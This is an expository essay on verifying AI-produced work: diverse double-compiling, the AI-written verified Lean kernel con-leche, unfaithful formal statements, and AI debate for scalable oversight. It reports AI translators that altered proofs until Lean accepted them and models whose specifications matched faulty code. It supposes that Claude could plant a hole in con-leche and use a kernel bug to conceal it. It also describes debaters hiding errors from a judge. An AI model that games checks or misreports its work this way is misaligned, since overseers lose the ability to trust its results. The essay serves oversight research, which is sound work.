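Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a practical test for Thompson's attack. Suppose a company has the source code of compiler A and a compiled copy of A that it doesn't trust. It also has an unrelated compiler, T. The test has three steps:

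1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, A1, has different machine code from the suspect copy, because T translates in its own way. But it should behave as A's source code specifies.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with A1, to get A2.
3. Compare A2 with the suspect copy, bit by bit.

If the suspect copy really came from A compiling its own source code, it must be identical to A2, because in both cases a program that behaves like A compiled the same code. If the suspect copy contains Thompson's hidden changes, A1 doesn't have them, so A2 doesn't either, and the comparison reveals the difference. The test requires A to give the same output each time it compiles the same code. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a planted attack.

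The main remaining assumption is that T contains no hidden change that affects this test. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* points out that T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, without invalidating the result. Using T to check A is better than switching from A to T, which would only mean trusting T instead of A. With the check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose T after the attack has happened.

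A match shows that people can find out what A does by reading its source code instead of its machine code, but it doesn't show that A is harmless. In an email discussion of Wheeler's work, Evron (2009) objected that the same problem arises in components beyond the compiler, until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that one can reasonably count many of those components as part of the "compiler". Hardware is harder to include, since comparing two chips is much more difficult than comparing two files.

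### Proving that a checker is correct

Even if a program matches its source code, the source code may be wrong. One way to address this is to prove the source code correct. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of ML, has a proof that extends to the compiler's own machine code.

People have also tried to verify proof checkers. The MetaCoq project did this for the proof assistant Coq, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) began similar work for Lean. Carneiro wrote a proof-checking kernel, lean4lean, in Lean itself so that people could use Lean to prove facts about it. It ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, which is written in C++.

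In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro distinguished between two needed proofs, one that the kernel accepts only what Lean's logical rules allow and one that those rules never lead to a contradiction. Carneiro worried more about the first, because trivial errors are easy to make in a large program. The kernel bugs that AI helped uncover in 2026 were programming mistakes, which supported this view. But the proof about lean4lean was still unfinished.

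*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, looked for a quicker route. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify the kernel nanoda so that it would justify each of its steps in a simpler logical system. This would have been a *verifying* checker, which produces a certificate every time it runs, rather than a *verified* checker, which has one proof that covers every run.

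After a few weeks the modified kernel could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but producing the certificates made it too slow. For example, when it worked out the result of applying a function to a value, it had to recheck that the value had the right type just to justify the step. Breitner abandoned the approach, but the work produced a useful tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated type definitions from five basic ones and proves that the rebuilt versions follow the expected rules.

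### What Claude proved about con-leche

The verified checker that followed was con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. The proof shows that every *environment* (a collection of definitions and theorems) that con-leche accepts has a *model* in set theory.

Roughly speaking, a set-theoretic model of Lean translates each type into a set, and each object of that type into a member of the set. For example, the claim that 2 is a natural number becomes the claim that 2 belongs to the set of natural numbers. A true statement becomes a set with one member, which represents its proof, and a false statement becomes the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, the proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept one.

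For con-leche, the theorem deals with both of Carneiro's concerns, because it connects what the program accepts directly to set theory. It assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because of a result by the logician Kurt Gödel.

The theorem doesn't show that con-leche is useful, since a checker that rejected everything would also never accept a false proof. Its usefulness has to be tested. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of 36 checkers, con-leche rejected 94 of 97 invalid proofs and accepted 144 of 150 valid ones. It declined to judge the other nine, so it gave no wrong answers.

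The theorem describes con-leche's source code, which still has to go through Lean's compiler. The compiler could contain a fault, and so could Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that the compiled program relies on to manage memory and do arithmetic with large numbers.

### A second version in Rust

Con-ron, the Rust translation of con-leche, runs without Lean's compiler or runtime. Breitner used AI to make it, and it comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Comparing its verdicts with con-leche's resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, except that Wheeler's method compares machine code.

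To prove facts about con-ron, Breitner used Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into mathematical functions that can be used in Lean proofs. Ho and Protzenko (2022) explain in *Aeneas* that the translation spares people from reasoning about the computer's memory, provided the code avoids certain features, including those that bypass Rust's safety rules. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used such tools on cryptographic code and had AI systems write the proofs. Lean's kernel checks such proofs but not the translation from Rust. If Aeneas translated con-ron wrongly, the proof would be about a slightly different program.

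Con-ron also gives no protection against a flaw in con-leche's algorithm, because it would follow the flawed algorithm faithfully.

A more direct way to stop relying on a compiler is to prove facts about the machine code it produces. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) did this for the software library behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor's instructions. A similar proof about a kernel would remove its compiler from the trusted base, though people would still have to trust the instruction descriptions and the hardware.

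### Does the circle undermine the result?

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct, and people now use con-leche to double-check the official kernel. The table shows where this reasoning is circular.

| Claim | Main support | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Con-leche's algorithm accepts no false proof | The official kernel accepted a proof of this | The proof exploits a bug in the official kernel, or set theory is contradictory |
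| The running con-leche follows its algorithm | Lean's compiler and runtime | A fault in either |
| Con-ron's source code follows the same algorithm | The official kernel accepted a proof of this | A bug in the official kernel, or a mistranslation by Aeneas |
| The running con-ron follows its source code | Rust's compiler and runtime | A fault in either |
| The official kernel was right about a new theorem | Con-leche and con-ron accept the same proof | Failures above that let this particular proof through |

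This differs from asking model B to grade its own verdicts, because con-leche runs its own code and can reject a proof that the official kernel has accepted. A bug in the official kernel doesn't create a matching bug in con-leche. At worst, the proof about con-leche depends on the bug and is worthless, which leaves con-leche as an unproved second kernel, like nanoda, that may still reject the false theorem.

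Some invented figures illustrate which faults must coincide for a false theorem to get through. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the official kernel has a bug that lets the theorem through, and an independent 10% chance that an unproved second kernel would let it through. If the official kernel has such a bug, suppose there is a 5% chance that the proof about con-leche depends on it, which would make con-leche no safer than an unproved kernel. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a fault in Lean's runtime lets the theorem through both the official kernel and con-leche, and a 1% chance that an unrelated fault lets it through con-ron.

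| Checks used with the official kernel | False theorem passes because of kernel bugs | False theorem passes because of a runtime fault | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved kernel that uses Lean's runtime | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Con-leche | 0.05% | 1% | 1% |
| Con-leche and con-ron | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.06% |

Proving con-leche correct nearly eliminates the first risk but leaves the runtime risk unchanged, so in this example it only halves the total risk. Adding con-ron removes most of the remainder.

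The 5% figure assumes an honest mistake. If Claude had known about a bug in the official kernel, it could have deliberately put a hole in con-leche and used the bug to "prove" that con-leche had no hole. Con-leche would then give no extra protection against a false theorem designed to exploit both the bug and the hole. The best defense is to have other kernels check the proof about con-leche.

The Lean Kernel Arena has done something close to this. One of its valid tests, named "con-leche", appears to contain the checker's own code and proofs. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and seven gave no verdict. The two that reject it also reject many other valid proofs, so their rejections are weak evidence against it. The 27 are not all independent, since several are variants of one another. Con-leche's acceptance of its own proof adds almost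 no evidence, because a checker that accepted everything would accept that too. But a fake proof would have had to exploit bugs in both nanoda and the official kernel, which makes the circularity much less worrying.

An AI judge's approval of another AI judge is much weaker support than the theorem about con-leche. In the payroll example, adding model C helped very little because it had the same blind spot as model B. If C also reviewed B's work and called it reliable, that would be one model's opinion of some examples, and C might miss the same errors as B. The theorem covers every proof that anyone could submit. B only has to be convincing to win C's approval, but Claude could fake the theorem's proof only by getting an invalid step past every kernel that checks it.

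### What the human supervisor contributed

Breitner chose the problem, suggested the first design and recognised that it would be too slow. He also knew the subject well enough to judge which parts of Lean's logic would cause trouble. Claude might not have produced con-leche without this guidance, but the proof's validity doesn't depend on Breitner's reputation or on whether he looked at it. Other people can check the proof by running several kernels on it.

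Two other checkers show how little one can infer from AI authorship alone. A developer had Claude write an entire kernel in Vow, a new programming language designed for AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the 97 invalid proofs. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*, Claude also wrote all the changes that turned nanoda into another checker, nanobruijn, which rejected all 97. Neither checker comes with a proof of correctness. Nanobruijn scored better than con-leche on the invalid proofs, because con-leche declined three of them, but nanobruijn could still have a bug that none of the 97 tests triggers.

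A knowledgeable person still has to judge whether the theorem about con-leche means what people think it means. If the theorem's definition of a model were too weak, every kernel could correctly accept the proof and con-leche could still accept false theorems. Breitner and other experts in Lean's logic are well placed to catch such a mistake, and they can read the definitions without reading the whole proof.

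This work has to continue as Lean changes. Lean's developers are simplifying the rules that kernels apply, and Breitner is updating con-leche and its proof to match. An AI could make these updates too, and the kernels would reject any invalid step. But they would also accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem, so after each update somebody has to check that the AI hasn't weakened the theorem to make the proof easier.

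## Who checks that the right statement was proved?

A weakened theorem is a danger for every formal proof, not only the one about con-leche, because a kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement matches the claim people care about. Buzzard's guide on the Xena blog gives the example of a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In words, it is:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

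The real theorem is about positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a false statement can be well formed.

If a mistake makes a statement unprovable, people will discover it when they try to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because an AI may then easily find a valid proof.

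### How much there is to read

Sometimes a reader can check this just by comparing the paper's main theorem with the one in its Lean code. Of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

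The classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, is much harder to check. An AI system built by the company Axiom has proved it in Lean. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. An expert checking 100 lines an hour would need 56 hours, which is tedious but possible.

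Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, though it sounds circular, because if the AI had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false. However, a proof of completeness does not rule out a definition that is too broad, since a list that included every group would also be complete. An unproved conjecture lacks even this evidence, and a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

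A short statement can also mislead. One version of the Goldbach conjecture is that every even number *n* from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes, *p* and *q*. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately altered this version by, in effect, replacing *p* + *q* = *n* with (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0. The two equations are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the altered condition for every *n*. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. Trying *n* = 20 reveals the problem, since 3 and 3 satisfy the altered condition but do not add up to 20.

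A statement can look correct but depend on a misleading definition. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny proves "2 + 2 = 5" in Lean by changing what the plus sign means.

### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning they allow infinitely fast flow at a point. The proof meets the official wording of a million-dollar problem set by the Clay Mathematics Institute. But that wording lets solvers apply an external force to the fluid, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most experts had been thinking of a fluid with no external force, and three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without one. The official statement therefore differed from the problem most experts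 had in mind before anybody wrote any Lean code.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Using AI to translate ordinary mathematical language into a formal one is called *autoformalisation*. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the written proof and found that they differ. In Lemma 8.6, the written proof controls the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean results need *m* + 5, so they are weaker. Elsewhere, the written proof and the code give different bounds on an effect of pressure and reach them by different arguments.

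Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But their finding means that the code does not verify the written proof, so a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere has to check it as carefully as if there were no Lean code.

Such mismatches are likely when an AI keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it. In one of the paper's examples, someone tries to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but wrongly factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, Astra returned a valid proof of the theorem, but it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and so did not verify the original argument, which is wrong.

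*LeanSide* (2026) measured a similar effect in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the system's translations unfaithful for 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but for only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. One main cause was that the system corrected small errors to make the Lean code compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

### Can any program always translate faithfully?

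Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation in general. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, the textbook's *n* and *r* do not exist, and Bastounis and colleagues hold that the remark has no faithful translation.

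Lean might not reveal the problem. The equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has a solution, such as *x* = *n* and *y* = 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation would therefore set *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean would accept the remark.

The theorem shows that, for equations with at least nine unknowns besides *n*, no algorithm can always decide whether the textbook's *n* exists, even with a way to tell whether any given program eventually stops. So no program can, for every mathematical text, either translate it faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation exists.

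This rules out a perfect universal translator, but it doesn't show that any particular translation is wrong. A translator can decline to translate difficult cases, or write "assuming that such an *n* exists" into the formal statement for a reader to judge. A more ordinary explanation for the Navier–Stokes mismatch is that nothing in Lean's check rewarded the AI for following the written proof.

### How often are translations wrong?

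The theorem gives no error rate, so researchers have to measure one. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on AI translations of 20 research papers on optimisation. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines textbook translations by three AI systems. For comparison, *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 statements that were written by hand, reviewed by other people and then audited by AI.

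| Study | Translator | Judge | Statements with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | AI | Two experts for each paper | 21 of 494 (4%) |
| Meek and colleagues | Three AI systems | An AI judge | 18%, 25% and 42% |
| Browning and colleagues | Mathematicians | AI auditors, with people reviewing their findings | 11 of 50 (22%) |

The rates are not directly comparable because the material and standards differed. Bai's figure has the strongest support because experts compared every statement with its source. All 21 unfaithful statements were in projects that compiled with no gaps in their proofs.

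Meek's figures are less certain. Two of the researchers re-graded 20 of the AI judge's verdicts on one system. They agreed with 18 and found the other two too harsh. For the system with the 25% rate, the judge mostly compared the Lean code with the system's own English descriptions instead of the textbook. But some errors were clear. For example, one textbook theorem covers square matrices of any size, and the AI proved it only for sizes 1 to 7.

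Browning's result shows that careful human reading also misses errors. The audits found missing assumptions, nearly all trivial, in seven of the published papers.

### When an AI writes the specification too

Mathematicians usually have an agreed informal statement to compare with the formal one. But for a program that should be "secure" or a model that should be "honest", somebody has to decide what the word means. The payroll company might define "secure" as "only payroll staff can open a payslip". A program could meet this definition and still let outsiders work out salaries from file sizes. Similarly, a model that never states anything false can still mislead people by leaving things out. Employees and customers may want a stricter definition than the developer does, so the choice should not be left to the developer alone, and especially not to the developer's AI.

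If model A writes both the program and its specification, one misinterpretation can affect both. Suppose A misinterprets a contract that sets overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, and uses 1.25 in both the program and the specification. The proof that the program meets its specification is still valid, even though both use the wrong rate.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related case. They gave three models a task description and a faulty C program, without mentioning the fault, and asked for a specification. The faulty program should fail against a faithful specification. Each model produced such a specification for only about a quarter of the 903 programs.

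Many of the other specifications were unusable or too complicated to classify, so this figure does not mean that three-quarters were misleading. The most dangerous result was a specification that the faulty program met. GPT-5.5 produced one for 33 programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 69 and GPT-5.4-mini for 83. The researchers' automated classification attributed 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 cases to the faulty code misleading the model, and the other six to a specification that was too weak.

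Judging specifications by how often programs pass would encourage models to write specifications that copy the code. On 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed 23% of the time when the models were given only the code, and 18% when they were also given the description. In one example, the code used a simple formula, and a specification that repeated the formula was easy to prove. A specification based on the description was closer to what the customer had asked for, but the verifier could not prove it.

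Models are also much better at writing programs than specifications. On the benchmark in *VeriContest* (2026), the strongest model succeeded at 97.5% of the programming tasks but only 57.2% of the specification tasks. Vempaty and colleagues had 1,316 programs for the same benchmark that were verified and passed their tests, but only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their specifications. A correct program with a bad specification may do no harm at first, but a later, faulty version could also pass verification.

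### Ways to catch a wrong statement

The simplest safeguard is a short statement that uses only definitions experts have already checked, as with the Riemann hypothesis. But this is often impossible. Browning and colleagues looked at 207 recent papers in a leading journal and judged that Mathlib had all the definitions needed to state the main theorems of only 40.

Tests with known answers can catch a specification that is too weak. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes an AI-written specification for a program that should turn "b" into "B" and "B" into "b". For lowercase letters, the specification required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned "b" into "Q" would meet it. The verifier accepted this specification and another that required nothing. A tester can expose both by checking whether they reject "Q" as the result for "b". *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed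 Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that the VeriContest benchmark includes wrong answers that a correct specification must reject. These tests cover only the mistakes that somebody thought to include.

Another approach is to prove consequences that a correct statement should have. The real Goldbach conjecture quickly implies that every odd number from 9 upwards is the sum of three odd primes, because one can subtract 3 and split the even number that remains. The altered version does not allow this step. One can also look for consequences that the statement should not have. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test to flag 225 statements. Two judges had both considered 17 of them faithful, but changed their verdicts on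 all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted two answers.

People can also have two models translate a claim separately and then ask for a proof that the translations are equivalent. A kernel can check that proof, but both translations may contain the same mistake, such as failing to account for zero. Translating the Lean code back into English makes it easier to read, but as Bastounis and colleagues point out, this translation may also be unfaithful. For this reason, *M2F* (2026) uses AI reviewers only to help sort statements and leaves the final decision to a human expert.

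Human and AI reviewers can also miss the same error. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), AI judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations. But a later check in Lean showed that one translation that both groups had approved was unfaithful. It used a definition of infinite sums that excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose total depends on the order of the terms.

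AI reviewers are most useful when, like the auditors of Browning's statements, they point to a specific error that people can confirm for themselves.

People therefore still need to read the final statement and any definitions it uses that experts have not already checked. AI can help by suggesting cases to test. People must also decide whether what the statement actually means is what they want. In the payroll example, somebody who knows the employment contracts must confirm that overtime pays 1.5 times the normal rate, because neither the program nor its proof contains that information.

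## Can opposing AI systems help a weaker judge find the truth?

A kernel can check only claims that are stated formally, and it must go through every step of the proof. A company that wants to know whether its payroll program treats part-time staff fairly has no formal statement to check, but it could ask two AI systems to argue about the question. One reason to think this might work comes from computer science, where a weak checker that asks the right questions can verify claims it could never work out itself.

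### Catching a false sum with two random numbers

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak checker, who may ask random questions. A standard example is the sum-check protocol, which checks the total of a formula's values over every combination of zeros and ones. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits the protocol to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

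For example, the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*²*y* + 2*x* + 3*y* has the values 0, 3, 2 and 6 at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the total is 11. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 12. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by the prime number 101, although the numbers below never reach 101.

1. The checker asks for the total as a formula in *x* alone, with *y* already summed over 0 and 1. The honest answer is *x*² + 4*x* + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, which would expose the lie. The prover instead sends *x*² + 5*x* + 3, whose values add up to 12.
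2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and substitutes it for *x*. The prover's formula gives 53, so the prover now has to defend the claim that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 53. The true total is 48.
3. The checker asks for *g*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The honest answer is 28*y* + 10, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 48. The prover sends 33*y* + 10, whose values add up to 53.
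4. The checker picks another random number, say 2, for *y*. The prover's formula gives 76. The checker works out *g*(5, 2) from the original formula, gets 66, and rejects the claim.

The prover could have escaped detection only by luck. Two different quadratic formulas agree for at most two values of *x*, and two different straight-line formulas agree for at most one value of *y*. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101, or about 3%, whatever the prover sends. The checker must also reject any formula whose degree is too high, because such a formula could agree with the correct one at many more points.

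With two variables, the checker could have just added four numbers. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, but the checker still needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the formula. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) shows that the chance that a false claim escapes detection is at most the number of variables times the formula's degree, divided by the size of the number system. For 100 variables, a formula of degree 3 and a prime near a billion, that is less than one in three million.

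Interactive proofs can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the checker in the example needed the formula itself, because it had to evaluate the formula at 5 and 2, while the original question used only 0 and 1. Nobody has a formula for a person's judgement of what is fair. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that these methods will carry over to human judgement, because one would essentially have to read the code that implements that judgement.

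### Narrowing a dispute until a judge can settle it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to find the weak point in the first one's argument. Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle that last point instead of comparing every possible destination.

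Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how the dispute shrinks. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
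|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, and 3 from 9 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 up to 12, and 2 from 13 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 up to 14, and 1 from 15 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not |

The judge only has to add pairs of small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 rounds. If Alice's first count had been right, she could have given a correct figure every time, and Bob would have had no error to challenge.

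Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, debate lets a judge that runs in polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If only one side argued, the same judge could only check solutions to NP problems, such as sudoku. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with *s* logic gates could answer the question, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

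Real debaters don't play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies. For debates in ordinary language, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, debate makes a favourable verdict more informative. When model B passed the payroll program, the clerk had nothing to check. But if Alice defends the program and Bob gains by naming a fault, Bob's failure to name one is evidence that the program is sound, provided that Bob could have found a fault if there was one.

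### Faults that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano had no fix for this *obfuscated arguments* problem at the time.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but her opponent, Bob, would have to factor the number to know which. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. His chance of guessing right every time until he reaches a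 single factor is practically zero.

In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test instead. But a long argument about economic policy or a large program may have no such test. Then both debaters may know that the argument contains an error, while the judge sees only that Bob has failed to find it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes one solution, called *doubly-efficient debate*. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge, which lets an honest debater win with a limited amount of computation. This assumes the whole argument is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For a program, Alice would have to explain every piece of code in enough detail to answer every plausible objection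 in advance.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) again let Alice split her argument into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the fault. He only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The further off Bob's estimate is, the larger the reward Alice can get.

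Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither debater can tell which it is. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she hides the fault among ten parts again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding a fault she can't find herself.

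For an honest Alice to win, she must know the right answer to every part of her argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts can't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose her argument has 100 steps, all true and all essential. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false without saying which. He then gives each step a 99% chance of being true but is certain that the conclusion is false. Alice can show only that he is off by one percentage point on any step, which is too small an error for her to win. The protocol will therefore reject some true arguments, including many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having Lean check the mathematical parts.

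Their guarantee also holds only on average across questions, and the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split.

Li and colleagues removed the first of these limits in October 2026. In their protocol, Alice says which parts of her argument are true. Bob can object that the argument is too fragile, or pick a part at random to examine, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. One random pick has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error, and ten picks have about a 95% chance. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol's rules make Alice lose if her argument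 is that fragile.

The measure of fragility, *ρ*, is about 4 when Alice names 66 papers and 50 when she names 50 papers. If each part splits into further parts over *d* levels, one run of the debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs give a 99% chance of catching the claim. Checking everything would mean settling 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, small questions.

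In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how they are made. Fragility therefore limits this whole approach to debate. For example, if every one of the payroll company's payslips must be right, a single error makes Alice's claim false, and random picks will probably miss it.

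### Does debate help human judges?

Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. In early studies, short debates about a story that the judge could not read did not help the judge, but later studies with skilled human debaters or stronger models found that debate did help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on tasks where the judge could see all the material. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden story rather than from judges reasoning better.

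Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, consulted AI, and chose again. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Others, for comparison, questioned a single AI *consultant*, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

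Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, so guessing again would have improved its accuracy too. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

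### Does debate help AI judges?

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, and the results varied widely by model. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Its experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

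Debate improved the judge's score in three of the five pairings of models and had no measurable effect in the other two. Where it helped, it cut the rate at which judges passed wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a company can check whether both conditions hold before it relies on a debate. To do so, it needs solutions reliably labelled as right or wrong. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that machine-generated labels were often wrong.

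Very weak judges may do better if the two systems cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step instead of competing. With one pair of models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but debate was about 3% to 4% better for stronger ones. But agreement between the models gives the judge little protection against errors both models make.

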